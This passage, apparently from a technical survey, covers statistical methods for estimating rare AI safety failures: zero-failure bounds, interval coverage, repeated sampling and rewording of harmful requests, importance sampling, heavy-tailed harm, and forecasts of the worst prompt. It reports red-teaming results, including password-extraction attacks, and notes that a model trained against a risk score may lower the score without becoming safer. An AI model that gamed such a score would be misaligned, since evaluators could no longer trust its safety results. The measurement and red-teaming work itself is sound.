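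Ye uses the full set of failure counts to get tighter bounds for a fixed benchmark. For every distribution of p, Ye calculates what share of prompts should have at least one failure, at least two, and so on. Ye discards a distribution if the observed shares differ from the calculated ones by more than chance would explain, and reports the lowest and highest results among those that remain. The 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for any number of prompts and runs and any set of failure probabilities, as long as the runs are independent. This guarantee covers all values of k at once, so an evaluator can choose k after seeing the data.

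For k far above n, though, the data support only a lower bound. Ye applied the method to a small reasoning model that had solved 89.1% of 1,060 competition mathematics problems at least once in 128 attempts at each. The interval for 1,024 attempts runs from 88.5% to 100%. The upper end is 100% because each unsolved problem might have a success probability too small to notice in 128 attempts.

The usual shortcut is to plug in the observed rates and estimate the uncertainty by resampling the problems. Here it gives a much narrower interval, 87.1% to 90.9%, but Ye found that such intervals for a closely related quantity contained the true value too rarely in 41 of 135 simulated settings.

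A lower bound can help show that a model can solve hard problems, but a developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound, about which the data provide the least information. Ye's method can therefore prove that retries are dangerous, but seldom that they are safe. SABER does give a usable number, which seems reasonable for comparing attacks that often succeed, or for planning a larger test, if k is no more than about ten times n. Approving a release because of a low SABER forecast would be unwise, since the forecast is reliable only if the assumed shape holds for the prompts that never failed.

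For moderate k, it may be simplest to run each prompt k times. At 10 cents per run, 1,000 runs on each of 100 prompts would cost at most $10,000, because the evaluator can stop testing a prompt once it fails. A million runs per prompt is impractical, so a forecast at that scale has to rely on an assumption about prompts that have not yet failed.

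## Few or no observed failures

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts ten times each and none of the 1,000 runs fails. The observed failure rate is zero, so the usual standard error, √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of runs), is zero too, as are clustered standard errors. The usual 95% interval therefore runs from 0% to 0%, which taken literally means that the model can never fail. But a model with a 0.1% chance of failing on each run would get through this test without a failure about 37% of the time.

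### The exact bound and the rule of three

A clean test can't show that the failure probability p is zero, but it does make large values of p implausible. If n independent runs share the same p, they are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true p is above this bound, a clean test had less than a 5% chance of happening. An evaluator who always reports the bound after a clean test will therefore report one that is too low in at most 5% of evaluations, whatever p is. The 95% confidence refers to this error rate, not to the probability that p is below the bound, which can't be calculated without a prior.

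The *rule of three* replaces the exact bound with 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the exact bound equals 1 − exp(−2.996/n), which is always slightly less than 2.996/n. The rule therefore gives a more cautious bound than the exact formula.

| Clean runs | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

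With no failures, the 99% bound is about 4.6/n, compared with 3/n for 95% confidence. If a long test produces one, two or three failures, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, 6.3/n or 7.8/n, respectively.

### What 1,000 clean runs rule out

The 1,000 clean runs came from 100 prompts, which may have different failure probabilities. For the fixed-benchmark target this makes no difference. The chance of a clean test is

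(1 − p_1)^10 × … × (1 − p_100)^10.

The geometric mean of the numbers 1 − p_i is at most their ordinary mean, which is one minus the average failure probability. The chance of seeing no failures in 1000 runs is therefore at most (1 − average)^1000, the same as if every run had used a single prompt with that average failure probability. A test with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the average.

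The bound for the population target is much weaker. Suppose the evaluator drew the 100 prompts at random from a wider set whose average failure probability is μ. The chance that a random prompt gives ten clean runs is the average of (1 − p)^10 over that set, which is at most 1 − μ because (1 − p)^10 never exceeds 1 − p. The chance that all 100 prompts stay clean is then at most (1 − μ)^100, which gives an upper bound on μ of 2.95%.

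Running each prompt more times doesn't lower this bound without an assumption about how prompts fail. If 2.9% of the wider set always fail and the rest never do, a draw of 100 prompts misses all the bad ones about 5% of the time, however often the evaluator runs each prompt. If bad prompts fail in half of their runs and the others never fail, the bound drops to 1.5%, and if bad prompts fail in a tenth of their runs, it drops to 0.45%. But if the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each, only the 20 requests are independent draws, and the bound without assumptions rises to 14%. The best remedy is to use more prompts, since 1,000 random prompts, each run once without a failure, would give a bound of 0.3% for both targets.

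The same test also bounds the failure probability of the worst prompt at 25.9%, because all 1,000 runs can be clean only if the ten runs on that prompt are clean.

Over a million uses, the clean test is compatible with up to about 3,000 failures if users send the tested prompts in equal proportions, about 29,500 if they send new prompts from the wider set, and 259,000 if attackers find the worst tested prompt and send only that. The true number could be zero in every case. To lower the first figure to one failure per million uses, the evaluator would need about three million clean runs.

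All these bounds also assume the judge detects every failure. If it misses a tenth of them, the evaluator has to divide the bounds by 0.9, which raises 0.3% to 0.33%.

### Five ways to calculate an interval

Evaluators who see a few failures usually want a lower limit as well. There are five common ways to calculate a 95% interval for a failure probability:

- The *normal approximation* takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
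- The *bootstrap* draws many new data sets from the observed scores, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their means.
- The *Wilson interval* contains every p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the observed rate.
- The *Clopper-Pearson interval* contains every p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the observed one, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high.
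- The *Bayesian interval* is the middle 95% of the posterior, here with a uniform prior.

| Method | No failures in 100 runs | One failure in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.18% to 5.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.24% to 5.4% |

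The bootstrap interval has zero width after a test with no failures, because resampling zeros gives only zeros. The upper limits of the last three methods nearly agree. They are higher than the exact one-sided bound of 2.95% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods by simulation. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation when samples are large. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage. Bootstrap coverage was also below 95%, especially on smaller tests. Wilson and Bayesian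 intervals had close to 95% coverage even on the smallest tests, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The simulation favored the Bayesian method because its uniform prior matched the distribution of the true rates. This match guarantees the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests but improved quickly with more data.

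More importantly for safety, very few of the simulated rates were close to 0 or 1, and the normal approximation's coverage is far below 92.5% when failures are rare. With p = 1% and 100 runs, its coverage is about 63%, because 37% of tests have no failures and give an interval of zero width. With p = 1/10,000 and 1,000 runs, it is 9.5%. The paper's title warns against using the method with fewer than a few hundred data points, but for rare failures the expected number of failures matters more than the number of runs. Even 10,000 runs at p = 1/10,000 give a coverage of only about 63%.

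The Bayesian interval in the table has a similar problem in the other direction. After 100 clean runs it starts at 0.025%, and it starts higher after any failure, so if p is 1/10,000, the interval never contains it. An evaluator who wants an upper bound can avoid this by taking the 95% quantile of the posterior, which is 2.9% after 100 clean runs. That bound depends heavily on the prior. With the earlier prior for rare failures, equivalent to 0.1 imaginary failures and 9.9 safe runs, it would be about 0.5%. The evaluator would need good evidence for that prior, because the 100 clean runs alone don't support such a low bound.

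The choice of method also affects comparisons. Suppose one model has no failures in 100 runs and another has three. With uniform priors, there is a 94% probability that the second model is riskier. But if the two were equally safe and three of the 200 runs failed, all three would come from the second model about 12% of the time. Ranking the models on this evidence alone would be unwise.

### Why coverage is uneven

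A test with n runs can produce only n + 1 failure counts, so each method can give only n + 1 intervals. Coverage at a given p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p. Coverage changes smoothly as p increases, except that it jumps when p crosses the end of an interval.

With 100 runs, the exact 95% upper bound is 2.95% after no failures and 4.66% after one. If the true failure rate p is just below 2.95%, every possible bound exceeds it, so coverage is 100%. If p is just above 2.95%, the bound is too low whenever no run fails, which happens 5% of the time, so coverage drops to 95%. As p rises, a test with no failures becomes less likely and coverage climbs to 99.2%, then falls back to 95% when p passes 4.66%. No rule can give exactly 95% coverage for every p unless it adds random noise to the interval.

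Clopper-Pearson intervals always have at least 95% coverage, so they are too wide for most values of p, the true failure rate. Wilson intervals have close to 95% coverage on average, but less for some values of p. With 100 runs and p just below 0.18%, their coverage is only 84%, because a single failure pushes the lower limit above p. An interval that lies above p exaggerates the risk, which is less dangerous than an upper limit that is too low.

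Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. That seems right for tests in which failures are fairly common, but the exact one-sided bound is better for a developer who wants to claim that a failure rate is below some limit. The method also has to fit the test's design. Latif and colleagues used Wilson intervals where they had one response per prompt. Where they had eight, they used a bootstrap that resampled whole prompts and kept each prompt's responses together. The bootstrap was reasonable with unsafe rates of 10% to 15%, but it would have given an interval of zero width on a test with no unsafe responses.

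### Harmful responses that appear after thousands of runs

Angell and colleagues show how much a short test can miss. They gave five open models the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT without a jailbreak. For each request, they took one response with greedy decoding (temperature zero) and then 10,000 at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one greedy run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
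|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking also depended on the number of runs. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 runs per request.

However, the temperature in the table changes along with the number of runs. The second column also shows the probability of at least one failure, which can only grow with more runs, so the rise from 1.6% to 74.0% does not mean that Llama's average failure rate is 46 times higher than it first seemed. False positives also accumulate over 10,000 runs. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe responses, a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure is much lower, which suggests that the judge's false-positive rate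 was below that level, at least for Olmo's responses.

A request that never failed in testing may still be unsafe. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a request's failure probability is 0.03%, which would still allow about 300 failures in a million uses.

A request that produced no failures in testing can also fail often after a small change in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful response more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 8 million in its original wording and 28% in one of the rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but new samples confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, 11% produced a harmful response within 100 runs in the original wording,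 and 61% did in the worst rewording. This is a good reason to take the 3% bound for new prompts seriously, even though the 0.3% bound is lower.

### How importance sampling saves runs, and when it fails

Direct testing becomes too expensive when p is very small, which is why Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. If P is a response's probability under the original model, Q is its probability under the modified model that produces harmful responses more often, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

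(1/k) × sum of (P/Q) × h.

The estimate is unbiased because each term has expected value p. Each possible response appears with probability Q and contributes (P/Q) × h, so the expected value is the sum of Q × (P/Q) × h over all responses. Q cancels, leaving the sum of P × h, which is p. The proof requires that the modified model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

In theory, this method can need far fewer runs than direct testing. In the earlier example, the modified model made every harmful response 1,000 times more likely, which raised the failure rate from p = 0.01% to 10%. With 500 samples, the standard error would be about 13% of p. Direct testing would need about 550,000 runs to do as well. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This reduction is smaller partly because real weights vary from response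 to response. Their direct estimates, based on 10,000 runs, were also too imprecise to show a much larger reduction. For example, ten failures in 10,000 runs give a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

The method fails when rare responses with large weights account for most of p. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful response:

| | Common under the modified model | Rare under the modified model |
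|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original model | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| Probability under the modified model | 10% | 0.001% |
| Weight | 0.0001 | 9 |

The true p is 0.01%. In 500 samples, the evaluator would expect about 50 responses of the common kind, which together give an estimate of 0.001%, a tenth of the true value. The other kind appears in only 0.5% of such tests, and a single one raises the estimate to about 1.8%, or 180 times the true value. The estimate averages exactly 0.01% across tests, but it is too low in 99.5% of them. The usual standard error in a typical test would be only about 0.00013%, so the evaluator would be confident in an estimate that is ten times too low.

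An evaluator can limit the error by keeping the modified model close to the original. If half the samples came from the original model, for instance, no weight could exceed 2. That would prevent the huge overestimates, but 500 samples would still miss the second kind of response about 97.5% of the time. Angell and colleagues blend the two models in a similar way and choose the blend that seems likely to give the lowest variance. In their tests, pushing the model too far towards harmful responses made the estimates less accurate.

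They checked their estimates against direct sampling, but only for requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 runs. Some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which is too small for any practical direct test to confirm. The rule of three can't confirm it either. If samples from the modified model contain no failures, the rule bounds only that model's failure probability, and the original model might fail in ways that the modified one rarely does.

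### Does shallow testing underestimate risk?

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* confuses bias with two other effects when it states that "shallow evaluation systematically underestimates operational risk".

Short tests often miss rare failures. A prompt with a failure probability of p = 1% has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three runs and a 37% chance in 100 runs, so longer tests find more prompts that can fail. The sample mean is unbiased for any number of runs, but its distribution is skewed when failures are rare, and short tests usually give an estimate of zero.

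Missed detection explains one of the paper's main observations, that 82% of prompt-model combinations had no failures in three runs. But if the scoring and conditions stay the same, neither missed detection nor skewness can make the average over many prompts rise systematically with depth. In the companion paper, Broadwater notes that this average is already above zero after one run, and says more cautiously that shallow evaluation "may mischaracterize" the risk.

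Some of the reported gap must have another cause. In the three-run round, Gemma 3N E4B had a mean safety score of 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B had 0.989. Applying the same three-level scale to the labels from the 100-run round gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Both rounds used the same prompts and temperature, and differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The two rounds probably differed in how they scored or combined the responses.

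Broadwater also suggests adding runs until the estimate stabilises, which happened after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. This is risky for rare failures. With p = 1/10,000, 99.5% of tests show no failure in 50 runs, so the estimate stays at zero and looks stable.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, provide the clearest evidence that the average doesn't depend on depth. They tested two models on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, with five runs per prompt and then 150 new runs. They also tested Qwen on StrongREJECT, with and without a system prompt about safety, and extended the first five runs to 25.

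| Test | Runs per prompt | Unsafe responses | Prompts with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5, then 150 | 7.50%, then 7.54% | 771, then 1,554 |
| AIR-Bench, Gemma 3n E4B | 5, then 150 | 0.63% both times | 84, then 290 |
| StrongREJECT, Qwen with safety prompt | 5, then 25 | 0.64%, then 0.59% | 4, then 6 |
| StrongREJECT, Qwen without it | 5, then 25 | 5.9%, then 6.2% | 36, then 57 |

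The unsafe rate barely changed, while the number of prompts with a failure doubled or tripled on AIR-Bench. Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average on these prompts, but not to find most of the prompts on which Gemma can fail.

### Which prompts to retest

Five runs without a failure are weak evidence that a prompt rarely fails, since the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is still 45%. After 150 runs without a failure, the bound is 2%. But running every prompt 150 times would take 30 times as many runs, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts with no observed failures were most likely to fail in a longer test.

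They trained a model on the results of the first five runs, using features of each prompt's text and a numerical representation of its meaning. To keep the test fair, they scored each prompt with a version trained without any prompts of the same intent. They then ranked the prompts that had not failed in the first five runs by score. For Qwen, 790 of 4,923 such prompts failed at least once in the 150-run round. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of these 790 prompts, compared with an expected 10% for a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7% of the 214 prompts that failed later.

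A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen. It placed 24% of the hidden failures in the top tenth of the ranking. An evaluator with a limited budget could reasonably start with this method. The results on StrongREJECT were similar, but they are weak evidence because each condition had only between two and 21 hidden failures.

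The ranking helps find failures, but a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking. Some hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge, because a single flag in 150 runs is enough for a prompt to count. When one of the researchers checked 200 responses, about a fifth of those the judge had flagged were not failures, and the judge had missed about a quarter of the real failures.

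Retesting only the riskiest prompts also biases the average if all the runs are pooled, because those prompts get too much weight. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against reading the failure rate among selected prompts as the rate for the whole set. The evaluator can correct this by also retesting a random sample of the other prompts. For Qwen, that could mean retesting all 771 prompts that had already failed, the 493 at the top of the ranking and a random tenth of the remaining 4,430. If each prompt in the random tenth counts ten times, the second-round scores from these roughly 1,700 prompts give an unbiased estimate for the full benchmark of 5,694.

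## When the mean gives no usable estimate of risk

A bound on how often a model fails doesn't limit how much harm each failure does, and expected harm depends on both. Even when every score is correct and the runs are independent, the average harm per run can be a useless estimate of expected harm, because there may be too few runs to estimate the true mean well or the true mean may be infinite. Even a well-estimated mean may have little relevance to the decision.

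### A mean that the runs cannot reveal

Suppose a minor-harm model does 1 unit of harm with probability 0.01 on each run, while a catastrophe model does 1,000,000 units with probability 10⁻⁸. Both have an expected harm of 0.01 units per run.

| | Minor-harm model | Catastrophe model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1,000 runs contain a failure | 99.996% | 0.001% |
| Standard error of the mean of 1,000 runs | 0.003 | 3.2 |
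| Runs needed for a standard error of 0.001 | 9,900 | 10 billion |

The sample mean is unbiased for both models. For the catastrophe model, however, it is zero in almost every test, and in about one test in 100,000 it is 1,000 units, or 100,000 times the true mean. Ten billion runs at 10 cents each would cost $1 billion.

An upper bound on the risk is valid here but too loose to be useful. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% bound on the failure probability is 0.3%, so a failure that does 1,000,000 units of harm could add up to 3,000 units to the expected harm per run, which is 300,000 times the true value. Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs needed, but only if the altered model produces the same catastrophic failure often enough to observe.

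### Severities with an infinite mean

In that example the harm of a failure is a fixed number. Real severities vary, and insurers often model large losses with the Pareto distribution. If the smallest harm is 1 unit, then

P(harm > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1,

where α, the tail index, determines how quickly large harms become rare. At α = 0.7, about one harmful run in five does more than 10 units of harm, one in 25 more than 100, and one in 126 more than 1,000. Every tenfold increase in harm makes it only five times rarer. Harms between 100 and 1,000 therefore add twice as much to the mean as those between 10 and 100, the next band adds twice as much again, and the total grows without limit.

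In general, the mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite for any α up to 2. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review what goes wrong when the mean is infinite, starting with the law of large numbers, which normally guarantees that a sample mean settles down. At α = 0.7 it never does:

| Harmful runs | Median harm of a run | Typical largest harm | Typical sample mean |
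|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 33,000 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 23 million | 600 |
| 10 million | 2.7 | 17 billion | 4,400 |

An evaluator who looked at only one of these rows might report its finite average, but collecting more data would only produce a larger average.

Squared-error loss has a related problem. The expected squared distance between the sample mean and any fixed number is infinite, so mean squared error can't rank the sample mean against other estimators whose mean squared error is also infinite. This distance can be infinite even when the mean exists. At α = 1.5, the mean is 3 and the sample mean converges on it, but its mean squared error is infinite however many runs are averaged. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many runs instead of the usual 100.

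A finite mean can therefore be impractical to estimate. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculates how many observations it takes to make a sample mean as stable as the mean of 30 observations from a normal distribution. A Pareto distribution with α = 3, which has a finite variance, needs 543. With α near 1.14, which matches the popular rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, it needs over a billion more observations than the normal distribution, because 18% of the expected harm then comes from events rarer than one in a million.

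Chen and Wang collect estimates of α from many fields. The estimates are between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses. None of these figures measures harm from AI, but cyber losses are relevant to agents that can break into computer systems. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that nobody can be certain that a real data set comes from an infinite-mean model, even when such a model fits best.

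Estimating α is difficult too. The Hill estimator, a standard method, uses only the k largest harms, with k usually between 1% and 5% of the data. It takes the logarithm of each one's ratio to the smallest of the k, averages these logarithms, and takes the reciprocal of the average. Its standard error is about α/√k. With 1,000 harmful runs and k = 20, an estimate of 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the mean is finite. Most safety tests produce far fewer than 1,000 harmful runs.

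A judge's ratings from 1 to 10 always have a finite mean, though the harm being rated may not. The ratings can hide this problem until someone converts them into money or lives lost.

### Why a distant bound does not help

One objection to an infinite mean is that real harms are bounded. A company can't lose more money than exists, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) notes that no disease can kill more people than are alive. Any bounded quantity has a finite mean, so the infinite mean seems to be an artefact of the formula.

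The objection is mathematically correct, but it helps the evaluator very little. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, reply that a bounded tail and an unbounded one look almost the same until the data come close to the bound. Suppose harms follow the Pareto distribution with α = 0.7, but any harm that would exceed 10 billion units is capped at that amount. The mean is now about 3,300, but the typical sample mean from 1,000 harmful runs is still about 80, or 40 times too low. If the bound were 1 billion, the mean would be about 1,700. The evaluator would need to observe a harm of more than 1 billion to tell the two bounds apart, and only about one such test in 2,000 would contain one.

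Taleb and Cirillo suggest a method for estimating the mean when the upper bound on harm is known. They transform the data so that harms near the bound stretch towards infinity, fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest transformed values, and convert the result back into a finite average, which they call the shadow mean. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this method to war casualties and reports a shadow mean almost three times the sample mean when the calculation includes smaller wars.

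The shadow mean improves on the sample mean, but it depends on the assumed bound and on having enough large events to fit a tail. Historians can use data from centuries of wars. An evaluator with a few dozen simulated failures could calculate a shadow mean, but the result would depend mostly on the assumptions.

### When the average answers the wrong question

In the running example, the evaluator can accurately estimate the average failure probability of 1.1%, but a developer worried about attackers needs to know about the two prompts that fail half the time.

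Two measures describe the bad end of a distribution. The 95% *quantile*, which people in finance call value at risk, is the level of harm that 95% of runs do not exceed. The 95% *tail value at risk* is the average harm of the worst 5% of runs. It also goes by the names conditional value at risk (CVaR) and expected shortfall. Consider two models with the same mean:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
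| Harm | 1 unit in 10% of runs | 10 units in 1% of runs |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 95% quantile | 1 | 0 |
| 95% tail value at risk | 1 | 2 |
| 99% tail value at risk | 1 | 10 |

The quantile makes model H look harmless because it doesn't depend on how large the harms beyond the 95% point are. If H's rare failures caused 10,000 units of harm instead of 10, the quantile would still be 0, while the 95% tail value at risk would rise from 2 to 2,000.

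The same measures also apply to prompts. In the running example, the 95% tail value at risk is the average failure probability of the worst five prompts. It is 20% there and 1.1% in the even model. Observed failure rates overstate this average, as they overstate the failure probability of the single worst prompt, so the estimate should come from fresh runs on the prompts that looked worst.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, brought these ideas from finance to the comparison of language models. They combined eight automatic measures of quality into one score per response, where lower is worse, and applied it to 5,000 samples. They then ranked models by *second-order stochastic dominance*. One model dominates another if its tail value at risk is at least as good at every level, from the worst responses up to the average of all of them.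 Anyone who dislikes risk would then prefer the dominant model. Flan-T5 came close to last in this ranking but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure. The contrast is a little unfair to averages, because a win rate counts how often a model beats the others and ignores by how much.

Later results suggest that the mean and the tail often rank models similarly. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three LLM judges score responses from 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and used the 95% tail value at risk as their main measure. The mean and the tail measure give the same ranking, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap second and third place. Abhishek and colleagues argue that the mean understates differences between models, but the best and worst models differ by a factor of about 14 on the mean, against 5 on the tail measure. They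 sensibly recommend sorting models into tiers, since some of the confidence intervals overlap, and warn that their scores are not probabilities of real harm.

Tail value at risk uses only a small share of the runs. At the 99% level, it averages just ten scores out of 1,000. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that an accurate estimate can take many complete runs, each with several model calls, and proposes using a first round to find the steps of a workflow that contribute most to uncertainty about the tail. Tail value at risk also requires choosing a level. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), people usually take it from regulation or try several values. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a more general measure for agents, a weighted average over all quantiles, which requires choosing weights instead of a level.

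Tail value at risk doesn't solve the earlier problems either. At the 99% level it is 1 unit for both the minor-harm and catastrophe models, and for the catastrophe model it still can't be estimated from 1,000 runs. For a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7, tail value at risk is infinite at every level, but the 99% quantile is about 720 and fairly easy to estimate from 1,000 harmful runs. This is why Chen and Wang advise using methods based on ranked data whenever an infinite mean is possible.

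### Forecasting the worst prompt

A deployed model may receive a million times as many prompts as the evaluator tested, so its worst prompt is probably one that nobody has seen. Jones and colleagues forecast how high that prompt's failure probability will be. Their method uses the fact that some prompts come much closer to failure than others, even if none has failed yet. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of m test prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
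2. Take the ten highest scores. The share of all prompts that score above the i-th highest is about i/m.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, through these ten points.
4. For n prompts in deployment, find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide class of distributions, the largest of many values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of the share of values above a high score then falls in a straight line as that score rises.

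Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then divides the exponent by 1.5. The forecast failure probability is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. The line therefore forecasts that some prompt in deployment will fail about once in 60 runs, even though no prompt in the test failed more than once in 10,000.

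Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. They used another model to generate 100,000 prompts for each substance or agent. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of sampling full responses and judging them. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p.

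| Worst-prompt forecasts | Tail line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The tail-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But if that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by 0.68 powers of ten. The most encouraging result for safety is that the method underestimated much less often than the baseline, because underestimates make a system look safer than it is.

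A smaller experiment was more like a real safety test. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether a substance-specific keyword appeared anywhere in the response. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest rate in the test set. These probabilities were much higher, though, which left less room for large errors.

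### When the forecast misses

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this but did not test what happens when it is false. The assumption is least plausible where the stakes are highest, because attackers change their prompts after seeing how a model responds and new users bring new kinds of request.

A forecast can be trusted only if the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but even then it can be wrong. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and split them at random into test and deployment sets. They then forecast the highest probability, across the deployment prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion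 parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

The forecast error has several parts. Random noise in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up when the line is fitted to ten points. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error arises when the test set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, where prompts tried to extract a password, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time. In those cases, the line would describe only ordinary attacks and the forecast would be too low.

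Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two score distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have tails that differ by an arbitrarily large amount when the deployment is large enough. Evidence that test prompts broadly resemble real traffic is therefore not enough to show that a forecast is reliable. When they drew test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

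Their own remedy is to train the model so that the forecast works. This cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. They point out that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so the developer should check it with other measurements.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful response, rather than the probability of one specified sentence. They reworded each of 309 requests 25 times, giving 7,725 prompts, and used 30% of these to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, which represented deployment. The predictions were quite accurate. But a random split puts versions of almost every request in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. The result therefore supports using the method for more prompts of the same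 kind, but not for new kinds of request.

The forecasts seem good enough to warn a developer that a test with no failures so far will probably show some if it is run more times, or to decide which model needs more testing, but a low forecast does not prove that a model is safe.

### Multiplying severity by likelihood

In January 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed that safety benchmarks measure risk as engineers do, by multiplying the severity of a failure by its likelihood. They also proposed adjusting failure rates for how often people send each kind of prompt, because two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied deployment risk.

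Multiplying a failure's severity by its probability is better than counting every failure as 1, and it gives developers what they need to estimate expected harm. But the result is 0.01 both for a model that causes minor harm (severity 1) with probability 0.01 and for one that causes a catastrophe (severity 1,000,000) with probability 10⁻⁸. The method also requires a finite average severity. For harms that resemble cyber losses, that average depends mainly on the assumed upper limit.

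Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the same product in a safety score for agents:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation,

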